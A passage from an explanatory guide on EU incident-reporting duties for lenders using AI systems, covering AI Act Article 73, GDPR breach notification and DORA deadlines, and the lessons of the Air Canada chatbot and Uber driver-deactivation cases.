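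The draft would require reports of fundamental rights infringements only when they significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale, such as when a credit-scoring system excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Confusingly, it also lists a single wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect harm, though one refusal would not normally meet that threshold. The most plausible reading is that the lender would have to correct the single refusal but report only a systematic fault.

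Article 73 limits the reporting duty to fundamental-rights incidents if the provider of a listed system is already subject to equivalent reporting rules in EU law. The draft treats DORA, which covers financial firms, as equivalent. Its example of a fundamental-rights incident is a model that uses postcodes and so rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods.

The provider also has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft counts software updates, configuration changes, edited log files and disabled monitoring tools as possible alterations. A provider that patches the system before informing the authorities could therefore break the rule, even if the patch is meant to help. Switching a function off first, as in the refund case,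 reduces the pressure to patch immediately.

The reporting duty in Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus on AI did not postpone it. But the amended Act on EUR-Lex delays the classification rules and the deployer's duties for listed uses, including credit scoring, until 2 December 2027, so the reporting duty probably has no practical effect on a loan model before then.

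The guidance may also change. After the Omnibus became law in July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted that the Commission had not published a final version of it. It also found that few member states had notified the Commission of their single points of contact for the Act, so a lender may have to ask which authority would receive its report.

#### Data breaches and technology incidents

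The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The firm must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware. It must also tell the people concerned if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

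A separate EU proposal may loosen these rules. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package*, it would require firms to notify authorities only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, give them longer to do so, and create a common portal for reports under several laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come. The 72-hour deadline applies until the law changes.

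The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, investment firms and many other financial companies. It concerns events that compromise the security of a firm's network and information systems and harm its data or services. The wrong refund deadline came from an authorised employee's typing mistake and affected a few hundred people, so it is unlikely to be a major incident. A lawyer could argue that the false document compromised the integrity of the firm's data, which is one reason to record the decision.

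The European Commission's *Article 5 Time limits for the initial notification* (2025), part of the detailed rules for DORA, requires firms to submit a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. They must submit an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first.

Suppose the assistant had instead shown customers other people's balances, and the lender learned of it at 10 am on a Monday. The lender would have until 10 am on Thursday to notify the data protection authority. If it classified the event as a major incident at 2 pm on Monday, its first DORA report would be due at 6 pm that day. The lender would know very little by then, so the compliance officer should have the form ready and practise filling it in during the rehearsal.

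### What failed at Air Canada and Uber

Air Canada had several opportunities to prevent or repair its chatbot's mistake. It could have compared the chatbot's answers with its own policy page, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt phoned the airline on the day of the first booking, and a representative estimated the reduced fare at about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that they discussed whether Moffatt could claim it after travelling, so the call did not reveal the error either.

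The complaint process found the error, but the airline treated it mainly as a fault in the chatbot's text. It noted the problem for a future update and offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon, but did not pay the difference in fare. It argued to the tribunal that the coupon should reduce any award, although Moffatt had never accepted the offer. The tribunal's decision does not mention any search for other customers who had received the same answer.

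Air Canada's evidence was also poor. Its defence based on the terms of its tariff failed because it did not produce the relevant part. It offered no evidence of the correct bereavement fare either, so the tribunal inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. A firm that preserves its documents on the first day of an incident can at least support its case with evidence later.

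The Uber cases, by contrast, concern decisions about people's work. Human review should have caught wrongful deactivations of drivers' accounts, and notices about the automated decisions should have helped drivers object. Uber could not show the Amsterdam court that the review was real, and the Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had not given the notices. Uber is appealing the authority's decision.

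A driver whose account is blocked by mistake loses income from the first day. The authority's fine came years later and goes to the state, so it does not replace lost earnings. Drivers need a quick appeal to someone who can restore the account and pay for the days lost.
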